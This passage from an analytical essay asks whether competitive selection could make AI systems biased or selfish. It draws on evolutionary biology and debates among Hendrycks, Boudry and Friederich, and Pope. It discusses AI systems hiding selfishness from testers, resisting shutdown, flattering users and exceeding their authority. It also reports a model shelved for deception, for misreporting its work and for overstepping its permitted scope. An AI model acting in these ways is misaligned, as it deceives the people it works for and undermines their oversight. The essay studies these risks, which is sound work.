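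Some errors of this kind can help a team. In experiments, people often co-operate with strangers they will never meet again, even though they would earn more by defecting. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that wrongly expecting to get away with selfishness has often harmed people more than doing an unnecessary favour. People may therefore overestimate the risk of being selfish, which makes them better teammates.

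### Overconfidence

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) presents a model in which people who overrate themselves do better than people who judge themselves accurately. Two individuals come across a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight and each lose *c*, and the stronger one takes the resource, which leaves him with *r* − *c* and the loser with −*c*. If neither claims it, neither gains anything.

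Each individual claims the resource if he thinks he is stronger than his rival. But he misjudges his rival's strength, overrating it by ε half the time and underrating it by ε the other half. He may also misjudge his own strength by a fixed amount *k*, which is positive if he is overconfident.

An unbiased individual (*k* = 0) sometimes overrates a slightly weaker rival and gives up a resource he would have won. If *k* equals ε, this never happens, because he overrates himself by as much as he overrates his rival. But when he underrates his rival, the two errors add up, and he challenges opponents up to 2ε stronger than he is. Against unbiased opponents, some of these challenges succeed, because a slightly stronger opponent may overrate him and back down.

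Once everyone is overconfident to this degree, the stronger individual always makes a claim, so a weaker one who challenges him always loses. Overconfidence can still survive, because someone slightly less confident would give up some resources that he could have won. These are worth *r* − *c*/2 to him on average, since his weaker rival fights half the time. He would also avoid some fights that he could not win, each of which would lose him *c*. If misjudgements are small, the two situations are about equally common, so the extra confidence is an advantage when *r* − *c*/2 > *c*, or *r* > 1.5*c*.

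Johnson and Fowler found that above this ratio the only stable population is one in which everyone is overconfident by exactly ε. Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable, and an unbiased population can be too if misjudgements are small enough. Below 1/3, an underconfident population is stable. In their simulations where the size of misjudgements followed a normal distribution, selection favoured overconfidence above a ratio of about 0.7, and accurate self-assessment was stable only at one exact ratio. Larger misjudgements led to stronger bias. Without misjudgement there would be no fights, because the weaker individual would always give way.

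Overconfidence that benefits individuals can be wasteful for the group. Each side loses *c* in a fight, so the pair loses 2*c* in total. If the resource is worth 1.6 times *c*, overconfidence is the only stable outcome, yet every fight leaves the pair worse off in total than if neither had made a claim. *Fortune Favours the Bold* similarly found that overconfident states came to predominate in a simulation of war, although moderately overconfident states did best.

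McKay and Efferson's reply to error management applies here too. The individuals in Johnson and Fowler's model follow a fixed rule and never weigh the prize against the risk. Someone who could weigh them might knowingly challenge a stronger rival because the prize was worth the risk. Johnson and Fowler accept that their rule makes individuals behave as if they had made such a calculation. They suggest that selection may have favoured the rule because it was quicker, less demanding or easier to evolve.

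In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) objected that explanations based on winning conflicts were still lacking in crucial respects. They proposed that a theory of evolved bias might need to examine the limits of the mechanisms that determine behaviour. An AI system that can compare stakes with odds benefits less from overconfidence than the individuals in this model.

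The model also assumes that one individual's gain is the other's loss. AI agents that were scored individually and competed for computing time could be in that position. Agents scored as a team would gain nothing by taking computing time from a teammate that could use it better.

### Self-deception

In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested another advantage of false beliefs. If animals deceive one another, selection will favour those that can spot deception. It may then favour deceivers who believe their own lies, since they would not give themselves away. William von Hippel and Trivers developed this idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They argued that a conscious liar may look nervous and has to keep both the truth and the lie in mind, which takes effort. Someone who believes the lie avoids both problems, and if others discover that it is false, he can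 say he made an honest mistake.

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of this theory in *Deception and self-deception* (2019). Participants took a difficult test, and the researchers told some that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. Those participants privately became more overconfident about their results than the rest. The researchers also raised some people's confidence through imprecise feedback, which made them more persuasive face to face. The experiment supports the idea that people adjust their beliefs when they expect to persuade someone, but it does not show that natural selection produced this tendency because it helps people persuade.

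One criticism of the theory is that people are poor at spotting lies. A review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) found that people tell lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If ordinary lies usually succeed, liars gain little from believing their own lies. Von Hippel and Trivers answered that most experiments use strangers who have little at stake and cannot question each other, so they may underestimate how well people detect lies in everyday life.

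In a reply to von Hippel and Trivers, Steven Pinker argued that researchers apply the idea of self-deception too widely. He accepted that self-deception could help when an audience can detect lies. But if the supposed benefit is greater motivation, a person could get it by becoming more ready to act, without believing anything false.

Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016), in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, extended the contest over a resource so that players could also bluff. They treated overconfidence as a form of self-deception and bluffing as deliberate deceit. Both traits evolved, but bluffing tended to reach a higher level. Selection may therefore favour bluffing more strongly than self-deception where bluffing works.

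Hendrycks raises self-deception in connection with efforts to make AI systems honest. A developer could examine a system's reasoning or internal activity for signs that it is saying something it represents as false. If the developer discards every system that shows such signs, honest systems will survive, but so might any that have come to represent convenient falsehoods as true. This is a conjecture, and it requires that saying the false thing earns a higher score. Teammates who see only each other's messages would not create the same pressure towards self-deception, because a deliberate lie and a sincere mistake can look identical in writing.

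### Arguing to persuade

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already think. This habit, called confirmation bias, seems a poor way to find the truth. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument, to persuade other people and to judge what they say. People who want to persuade others have little use for points against their own case, so on this theory confirmation bias helps them persuade.

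The theory predicts that people will judge other people's arguments more critically than their own. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). They asked people to justify their answers to reasoning problems, then showed them one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected the argument.

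It also predicts that people will reason better in groups whose members disagree. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must say which ones they need to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people pick E and 4, or E alone. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998), 9 per cent of people working alone solved a puzzle of this kind, compared with about three-quarters of the groups.

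One-sided reasoning can help a team by dividing the work. Each member looks for the best case for his own view, and the others look for flaws. But if everyone starts with the same view, they will all find more reasons for it and nobody will look for flaws. This is a particular danger in a team of identical AI copies.

Selection favours the bias when an individual gains from persuading others. A developer would create this condition by rewarding an AI system for convincing a judge, unless the judge was good enough that accurate arguments were the most convincing.

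### Favouring one's own group

In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated simple agents on a grid. Each agent had one of four colours and two rules, one for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and one for whether to help neighbours of other colours. Giving help lowered an agent's chance of reproducing by 1 percentage point, and receiving it raised that chance by 3. Offspring appeared next to their parents and, apart from occasional mutations, inherited their colour and rules.

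By the end, about three-quarters of agents helped only their own colour, one of four possible combinations of rules. The colours had no significance at the start, but because offspring stayed close to their parents, a neighbour of the same colour was likely to be a relative and to follow the same rules. Hamilton's rule explains why helping such neighbours could spread. When the recipient gains three times what the helper loses, selection favours helping if relatedness is above 1/3.

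Roger Whitaker, Gualtiero Colombo and David Rand, in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (2018), modelled co-operation based on reputation instead of family ties. Their agents chose whether to donate to others, based partly on how those others had behaved, and copied the strategies of more successful agents. Each agent also had a level of prejudice that made it less willing to donate outside its group. Prejudice and co-operation within groups evolved together. Prejudice was lower when agents learned from other groups as well as their own, and also when the population had more separate groups.

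The agents in both simulations followed simple rules, so favouritism does not require hatred or advanced reasoning. It does not require a false belief either, because colour in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation was a useful guide to who would help in return. Favouritism becomes a bias when someone keeps trusting such a marker after it has stopped predicting behaviour, or infers from it that outsiders are less competent.

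Selection could favour bias in AI systems if they dealt mostly with their own kind and developers copied whichever systems did best. This favouritism would do no harm inside a team of a single kind, but in a mixed team agents might withhold help from models they did not recognise as their own, or ignore their good advice.

### Biases as by-products

Any of these biases might have evolved without being useful. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this point about traits in general in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). A dome set on rounded arches leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of making the same mistake when they invent a purpose for every trait and,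 if one explanation fails, replace it with another.

Biases could be by-products of limited time and computing power. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths examine how a mind should reason when thinking uses up these resources. Their approach can explain anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay too close to the first number a person considers. Suppose someone starts from 100 when the right answer is 200, and each step of thought closes half the remaining gap. The first four steps reduce the error by 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. If a step is worth the time and effort only when it reduces the error by more than 10, it makes sense to stop after three, at 187.5. If a reduction of more than 1 is enough, it makes sense to take six, which brings the estimate within 2 of the right answer.

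The by-product explanation fits some biases less well than others. Haselton and Nettle object that people learn to fear snakes and spiders more readily than electrical outlets, even though outlets are now more dangerous to most people. A general shortage of computing power would not predict that pattern. People also overrate their own desirable qualities but not those of third parties, though this alone does not show whether the benefit of doing so comes from motivation, persuasion or something else.

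If biases are by-products, removing competition from AI training will not necessarily remove them. An AI system with limited computation may still stop thinking too soon, and a language model may pick up human biases from the text it learns from. Copies of one model would then tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more copies would do little to correct them. Cheaper computation would reduce the biases that come from stopping too soon, but it would not remove the reward a developer gives a system for persuading a judge with one-sided arguments.

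| Bias | When selection favours it | Could an AI system meet the condition? | Likely harm to a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated fear of a danger | Missing the danger costs more than a false alarm, and the agent cannot respond well enough with accurate beliefs | Unequal costs are common, but training could change the agent's actions without distorting its beliefs | False alarms that teammates copy |
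| Overconfidence | Rivals misjudge each other, the prize is large compared with the cost of conflict, and they cannot weigh the two | Partly, if agents compete for resources under separate scores; less so if they can weigh stakes against odds | Wasteful conflict over resources |
| Self-deception | Misleading others pays, and they can detect deliberate lies | Possibly, if developers reward a falsehood but discard systems they catch lying | False reports that pass checks for honesty |
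| One-sided argument | Persuading others pays more than informing them | Yes, if developers reward a system for convincing a judge who misses errors | Shared mistakes that nobody challenges |
| Favouring one's own group | A recognisable marker predicts who will help, or agents mostly deal with and copy their own group | Yes, if systems of one kind mostly work together and developers copy the most successful | Poor co-operation between different models |
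| Shortcuts in reasoning | Further thought costs more than the extra accuracy is worth | Yes, even without competition | The same errors repeated across copies |

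## Whether the development of AI is a case of natural selection

The objection's second premise is that developers will produce advanced AI by a process that resembles the competition among our ancestors. Training could be such a process, but so could what happens afterwards, when developers, buyers and governments keep some systems, copy or build on others, and discard the rest.

### Lewontin's three conditions

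In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble the earlier ones they came from (retention), and some variants must leave more copies than others because of their differences (differential fitness). The conditions do not require genes, so Hendrycks can apply them to web browsers, among other things. Early browsers differed in their features, new versions built on old ones, and people stopped using Internet Explorer once it became slow and many websites no longer worked in it. Microsoft's replacement for it uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a rival.

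Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three conditions for natural selection. He expects many different AI agents instead of a single dominant one, because armies, companies and individuals will each want agents adapted to their own needs. The retention condition is easily met because developers often adapt earlier models. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. Fitness will differ because people will adopt accurate, cheap and reliable systems more widely, and competitors will imitate those systems.

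This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but it shows only that selection occurs. The traits that spread depend on what leads people to copy a system. If honest systems sold best, a population of AI systems could meet all three conditions and become more honest with every generation.

### Why the winners would be selfish towards people

Hendrycks expects competition to favor other traits. He imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law and less responsible ones telling theirs not to get caught breaking it. An agent told only not to get caught can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that helps and nobody will notice. It will therefore tend to get better results, and other companies will copy it.

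He expects agents that merely appear useful to have a similar advantage, since a customer who can't check an agent's work may keep it anyway. Agents that are hard to switch off would also last longer. A company will drop an agent it can easily do without before one it has built into its daily operations.

Competition would also weaken supervision. In another of Hendrycks's examples, an AI system writes successful advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. The company then finds it cheaper to ask for a whole campaign and stop checking the details, and more cautious companies fall behind. Hendrycks sees the same pattern in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are much harder to understand.

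Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" broadly. An AI system that takes over someone's job counts as selfish even if it is unaware that people exist. For simplicity, he also often calls AI systems selfish if they are altruistic towards each other but not towards people.

He doubts that the mechanisms that make animals co-operate would protect people. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and an AI system far more capable than any human would gain little from our favours. People rarely co-operate with ravens for the same reason. Selection between groups would favour mixed groups of people and AI systems only if the people improved the group's results. Kinship would lead AI systems to favour each other over us.

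Hendrycks argues that moral reasoning could still lead very intelligent AI systems to treat people well only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and the systems would act on them. He thinks it would be reckless to rely on all three.

### Domestication

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. Their paper, *The Selfish Machine*, which Boudry summarises in an essay of the same name, argues that he uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions can be met even when someone chooses which individuals reproduce, as in dog breeding. But the selection that tends to produce selfish animals is blind, meaning that nobody guides it towards a goal. Showing that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions therefore does not show that it is blind selection.

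Dogs vary, they inherit traits, and some have more puppies than others, yet most breeds are friendly. People have usually killed dogs that attacked humans, or at least not bred from them. Boudry and Friederich consider an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

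A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich claim that the result depends on what the selectors want. But selectors also get any traits that accompany the ones they measure, as the egg companies' violent hens showed.

In the essay version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry adds that domestication has never completely removed the instinct for self-preservation. Even after thousands of years of breeding, cattle still struggle when people try to slaughter them. But cattle inherited that instinct from wild ancestors, which AI systems don't have, so AI developers may have less to remove, unless training produces a similar motive.

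### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich support their argument with an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He treats natural selection as a matter of degree and places each process in a "Darwinian space". This works like a graph in which each axis measures one way of resembling a textbook case. Wild animals lie near one corner. Empires lie further away, because they grow at each other's expense but don't have offspring in any clear sense. Most computer viruses are also marginal, since they spread without mutating. AI development differs from the textbook case in several ways:

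| | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes, whose effects engineers can partly predict |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including those of rival firms |
| What decides which variants spread | Survival and reproduction, with no goal in view | Choices by developers, buyers and regulators |

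Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent agents direct AI development, particularly by choosing which variants spread. The other differences affect how selection works, but they don't reliably prevent bad outcomes. For example, Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection weakens when firms share improvements, because lines of descent become tangled. But sharing could also help a harmful trait spread. If one company found that flattering users increased sales, its rivals could adopt the technique within months, whereas a useful gene in one species of mammal rarely reaches another.

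Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one situation, in which AI systems copy themselves without supervision, vary, and compete for computing power and money. Such systems would have "gone feral" like escaped livestock, and over many generations the competition would probably produce systems that sought dominance and resisted being switched off. Boudry and Friederich note that losing human control would not always lead to blind selection, since intelligent systems might plan their own successors. But those systems could plan for goals that people do not share, so this possibility offers little reassurance about safety.

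A more immediate worry is that an AI system might understand what its developers are looking for and hide its selfishness until it is released. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the system is already selfish. Natural selection could have made it selfish only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last, without the developers noticing and responding. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but if selfishness had some other origin, testing could favour the systems that hid it best.

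AI systems might also become selfish without any selection. Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself, and that acquiring resources is useful for most goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Boudry and Friederich set it aside as a separate question in their reply to Hendrycks. Hendrycks thinks competition would restrain the most extreme cases. An AI system that pursued only paperclip production, a standard example, would do badly against rivals that did not waste resources on a senseless goal.

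### Whether competition leaves the breeder a choice

In an appendix to his 2023 paper, Hendrycks explains that he does not separate artificial selection from natural selection because the people who choose between AI systems are usually competing themselves. A company that picks a safer but less effective system may lose customers to one that does not, so its choice depends more on competition than on what it would ideally want. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection. He adds that once businesses depend on systems with a certain trait, it may be too late for developers to select against it.

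Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had expected competition to erode its standards. Boudry argues that even rival states would not want AI systems that might turn against their makers.

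Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, while a general AI system has countless uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But they point out that farmers bred crops successfully for centuries without knowing about DNA, though some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

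Still, a poisonous potato sickens the person who eats it, and a plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers. But the buyer of an AI agent might never learn that it had misreported its work, and might even profit if it deceived someone else. The comparison with airlines therefore works best for harm that customers suffer and can see. Harm to outsiders would have to be made expensive mainly through law and liability.

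Once AI systems are in use, some will spread more than others because of what they do, whichever training method produced them. People who dismiss the evolutionary argument because evolution is slow and wasteful, and because developers have better methods such as gradient descent, are treating evolution only as a technique that a programmer can choose not to use. Better training methods could even speed up selection, because they supply more promising variants than random mutation does, and developers can copy software around the world in seconds.

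How far selection would favour a harmful trait depends on the trait's advantage and on how often people catch it. Suppose an agent that exceeds its authority gets 20 per cent more users than an obedient one if it goes unnoticed, but developers discard it if they catch it. If they catch it with probability *d*, it leaves 1.2 × (1 − *d*) copies for every copy of the obedient agent. It therefore becomes more common only if *d* is below 1/6, or about 17 per cent, so even fairly unreliable testing would keep such agents rare. If being caught only halves the number of copies, the threshold rises to about 33 per cent.

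If developers instead catch only a tenth of these agents, the agents have an advantage of 8 per cent in each generation and take about 60 generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. With a new generation every two months, that would take ten years, which would give people time to notice the trend. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems that redesigned themselves could go through several generations in minutes, which might leave no time to respond.

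### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI had to choose between a more capable model and a better-behaved one, and it shelved the more capable one, GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model that it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on a report in The Wall Street Journal, the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out, without checking first.

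This is roughly what Boudry and Friederich would predict, since the developer looked for unwanted traits and refused to distribute a model that had them. OpenAI had also slowed the release of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety testing because the model's hacking abilities might have reached a critical level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from use inside the company.

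Other details support Hendrycks's argument. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. Customers want agents that finish the job, so a company that selects for persistence may get overreach as well. The fault also reversed an earlier improvement. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the predecessor was better at staying within its authorised scope than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

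Neither fault is clearly selfish. An agent that uses a forbidden tool to finish its user's task may just be overzealous. Misreporting its work would be selfish if it earned the agent a higher score at the user's expense, but OpenAI had not yet established the cause when it shelved the model.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. In Lewontin's terms, the company retained most of the system and rejected one variant. Rejecting it may have been enough to remove the faults if they came from the training that followed the base model, but they could return in later versions if they came from the base model itself.

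The decision shows that a leading company can give up a release amid intense competition, but not how often companies will do so. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, because its agents had escaped from test environments in the preceding months and broken into outside systems. (To be feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense, a system must also reproduce without human control.) Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, only days after its main rival, Anthropic, had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on.

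On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI said that the new model followed users' directions more closely when producing documents, and that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg gives no results for deception or for staying within scope, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had corrected the faults or accepted some of them to compete.

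A company that rejected every model it caught deceiving could still release one that deceived well enough to pass its tests. In the GPT-6.1 case, the tests caught one model whose faults were detectable. That case cannot show how often deceptive models pass, because a model that passed would look like a success.

The reported faults involved how the model dealt with its users and its limits, not with other agents. Selection by customers may affect these two kinds of selfishness differently. A company that runs a team of agents loses money when they mislead or obstruct each other, so it has a reason to replace them even if it doesn't care about safety. It has much less reason to replace a team whose agents work well together but mislead outsiders.

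## How training methods differ from natural selection

Companies and their customers choose among finished AI systems, but a system's traits form during training. If training works like natural selection, competition could make a system selfish before anyone decides whether to release it. Whether training works that way depends on the method, and above all on what the developer rewards.

### What each method changes and rewards

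Natural selection acts on an animal's whole life. If an animal hides food from its group, whether the habit spreads depends on how many offspring the animal leaves, which also depends on its speed, health and luck. A harmful habit can therefore spread for a while alongside useful ones.

Evolutionary training also judges a model as a whole. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tuned language models with a simple version known as evolution strategies. In each round, their program made 30 variants of a model by adding small random numbers to all of its parameters. Every variant attempted the same tasks. The program then shifted the original model's parameters towards the variants that had scored above average and away from the rest. It discarded all 30, including the best one, and made new variants of the shifted model. (Genetic algorithms, another kind of evolutionary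 training, keep the best variants and copy them.)

Reinforcement learning usually keeps a single model and varies its behavior. In GRPO, a common method for language models, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. If training rewards only the final result, every step of a successful answer typically gets the same credit, including steps that didn't help. An agent that ignored a teammate's message but still finished the task could become more likely to ignore messages.

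Gradient descent on human-written text is the training method least like natural selection, because the models do not compete. Each error in predicting the next word leads to a correction for that word. A model can still pick up selfishness by imitating selfish writing.

| | What varies | What receives a score | How credit reaches one behaviour | Does an agent's survival depend on its own success? |
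|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | An animal's lifetime reproduction | Through its effect on the number of offspring | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | A model's parameters | Each variant's total on a set of tasks | Through its effect on the total | No, the program discards every variant |
| Reinforcement learning | A model's actions | One action or a whole attempt | Directly if each action has its own reward, otherwise through the result of the attempt | Usually not |
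| Imitating text | Nothing at random, since the error determines each change | Each predicted word | Directly | No |

Natural selection favours self-preservation, but imitating text creates no such pressure. Reinforcement learning can create a similar pressure, even though no agent reproduces. If someone switches an agent off halfway through a task, it doesn't receive the reward for finishing, so training may favour agents that avoid shutdown.

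### Human evolution as a guide to AI training

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks we can learn almost nothing about AI from human evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he responds to people who expect AI to make a sudden leap in ability, as humans did relative to other animals, and to outpace safety methods. He attributes the human leap to a large difference in power between two learning processes in evolution. A brain learns throughout its life, while natural selection makes one small adjustment to the species per generation. If a brain updates twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution.

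Before human culture, nearly everything an animal learned during its life was lost when it died. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned, and Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

Developers have no reason to copy this arrangement. They would have to let a model learn for a billion steps, delete it, and then make one small change to the learning method. Pope points out that when researchers tried a two-level process, the inner level used only 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, and later work got about the same performance with almost no inner level. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, which changes the model's behaviour directly.

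The same difference matters for selfishness. Evolution could only change the genes that build drives such as hunger and leave each brain to learn from those drives, so it could not correct individual selfish acts. A developer who sees a model undermine a teammate during training can penalise that act, and the next update will make it less likely.

Pope's argument is a good reply to the prediction that AI will be selfish simply because evolution made people selfish, but a weaker reply to the claim that rewarding agents for beating each other will teach them to harm each other. The flour beetles that Muir selected evolved to eat their slower rivals without any culture, the feature of human evolution that Pope emphasises. Pope also writes that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it likelier to do similar things in similar situations. If so, an agent that earned rewards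 through sabotage would probably sabotage again in similar contests. It is harder to say whether it would also do so in a team, because a team may not resemble those contests.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, instead compares training an AI system to the learning one brain does in a lifetime, and compares evolution to the work of the people who write the training program. The genome then corresponds to the program's code. Both set up a way of learning and the rewards to learn from, but contain little of what the finished mind will know. Pope agrees that lifetime learning is a more informative comparison than evolution, though he considers that a very low bar.

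If Byrnes is right, some human selfishness comes from rewards that evolution built into the brain, such as relief from hunger or pleasure in high status. Developers do not have to build similar rewards into an AI system. But they might reward it for finishing ahead of other agents, which would give it part of what evolution gave humans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI training to the evolution of a squirrel that hoards nuts. The squirrel's ancestors survived more winters if they had a slight urge to hide food. They did not need to understand winter, and evolution could produce the urge far more easily than a brain that planned ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent also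 strengthens whatever most easily improves the score, even if the result is a drive that nobody intended.

They suggest that this has already happened with flattery. Training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and the models seem to have acquired an impulse to flatter instead of a wish to help. Helping people and getting them to say they were helped fitted the training data equally well. But this example is also consistent with Pope's view, since he would expect a model rewarded for flattery to flatter more.

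Yudkowsky and Soares expect the unintended drives to be strange ones, and they think that training methods with no parallel in biology would go wrong too. Their view therefore gives little support to the idea that AI systems would repeat the particular vices of human teams. A strange drive could still spoil teamwork. An agent with an urge to please might approve a teammate's faulty work. Like a user's rating, a team score rewards both agents that want the team to succeed and agents that only want a high recorded score. The two kinds of agent would behave differently once they had a chance to alter the record.

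In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023) draw lessons from biology without assuming that training resembles evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but evolved similar bodies, because both need to swim fast without wasting energy and water resists them in the same way. If different kinds of systems keep acquiring the same trait, the pressure behind it may be general enough to affect AI as well. The two writers warn that such pressures act only under certain conditions, which can be hard to identify. For example, invertebrates in the same waters did not evolve dolphin-like bodies.

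Trees that shade their neighbours and tumour cells that outgrow theirs are very different, but both gain at the expense of others nearby. If that is the condition that matters, an AI agent could meet it under any training method that rewarded it for gaining at others' expense.

### When mutation amounts to gradient descent

Mathematical work by Oliver Sourbut supports the idea that the choice of training method matters less than it seems. He has shown that a simplified form of natural selection moves in the same direction, on average, as gradient descent. In his simplest version, a parent has two offspring with tiny random mutations, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, so without selection they would cancel out on average. Selection shifts the average towards the direction that improves fitness fastest, which is also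 the direction gradient descent would take.

Real evolution violates all of Sourbut's assumptions to some extent. Genes are discrete, sexual reproduction mixes them, and a trait's fitness depends on what other animals do. Critics also object that evolution and training match only loosely, since the size of each step follows different rules. They think the comparison shows little more than that both processes make local improvements and involve chance.

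Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a more precise result about neural networks. Their procedure adds a small random number to every parameter of a network and measures the error again. If the error has not risen, the procedure keeps the change. If the error has risen by Δ*U*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−*β*Δ*U*), so a large *β* means that harmful changes rarely survive. For very small mutations, the parameters *x* then follow

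d*x*/d*t* = −(*βσ*²/2) ∇*U*(*x*) + random noise

where *σ* is the typical size of a mutation and ∇*U* is the direction in which the error rises fastest. Without the noise, this is the equation for gradient descent, with *βσ*²/2 as the learning rate. If the procedure never accepts a harmful change, the network still moves in the same direction, but the length of its steps no longer depends on how steeply the error falls.

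The researchers tested this on small networks, including one with 90 parameters and another with 7,489, that learned to reproduce a wave-shaped curve. Individual runs strayed a good deal from the path of gradient descent, but the average of many runs stayed close to it. With larger mutations, the average no longer matched that path.

The proof covers a single network that changes by trial and error. It requires that mutations be small and that the network's error depend in a fixed way on its parameters. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, such as populations of networks that exchange information or mutations that alter a network's structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

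Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) extended the result to much larger models in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. They proved that updates from evolution strategies approach the gradient if mutations shrink quickly enough as models grow. A mutation changes every parameter, so in a model with a hundred times as many parameters, same-sized changes to each one move the model ten times as far. The change to each parameter therefore has to shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of parameters.

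To save memory, Sarkar and colleagues also built each mutation from far fewer random numbers than the model has parameters. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters has about 16.8 million entries, but their method can mutate it using as few as 8,192 random numbers. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) found in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that this shortcut can make the average update differ from the gradient, and they constructed a case in which it moves a model away from the best nearby setting. The discrepancy shrinks with smaller mutations and vanishes if the score is a quadratic function of the parameters.

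These results mean that a developer who replaced gradient descent with small random mutations, but kept the same fixed score, would on average push the model in nearly the same direction. Using an evolutionary method is therefore not enough reason to expect selfish behaviour, which could also arise under gradient descent if the score rewards harming others.

When agents compete, the score is no longer fixed, because each agent's result depends on what the others have learned. This complicates both methods. Two agents trained against each other with gradient descent each face an opponent that keeps changing, much as competing animals do.

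### Why the scoring rule matters more

Suppose two agents meet once, and one of them can help or sabotage the other. Either act costs the agent 1 point. Helping gives its teammate 3 points and sabotage takes 3 away. Nobody can retaliate or learn of the act later, and the teammate is not a copy whose behaviour changes along with the agent's. The value of each act in training then depends on how the developer scores the agent:

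| Scoring rule | Helping | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Own: the agent's points | −1 | −1 |
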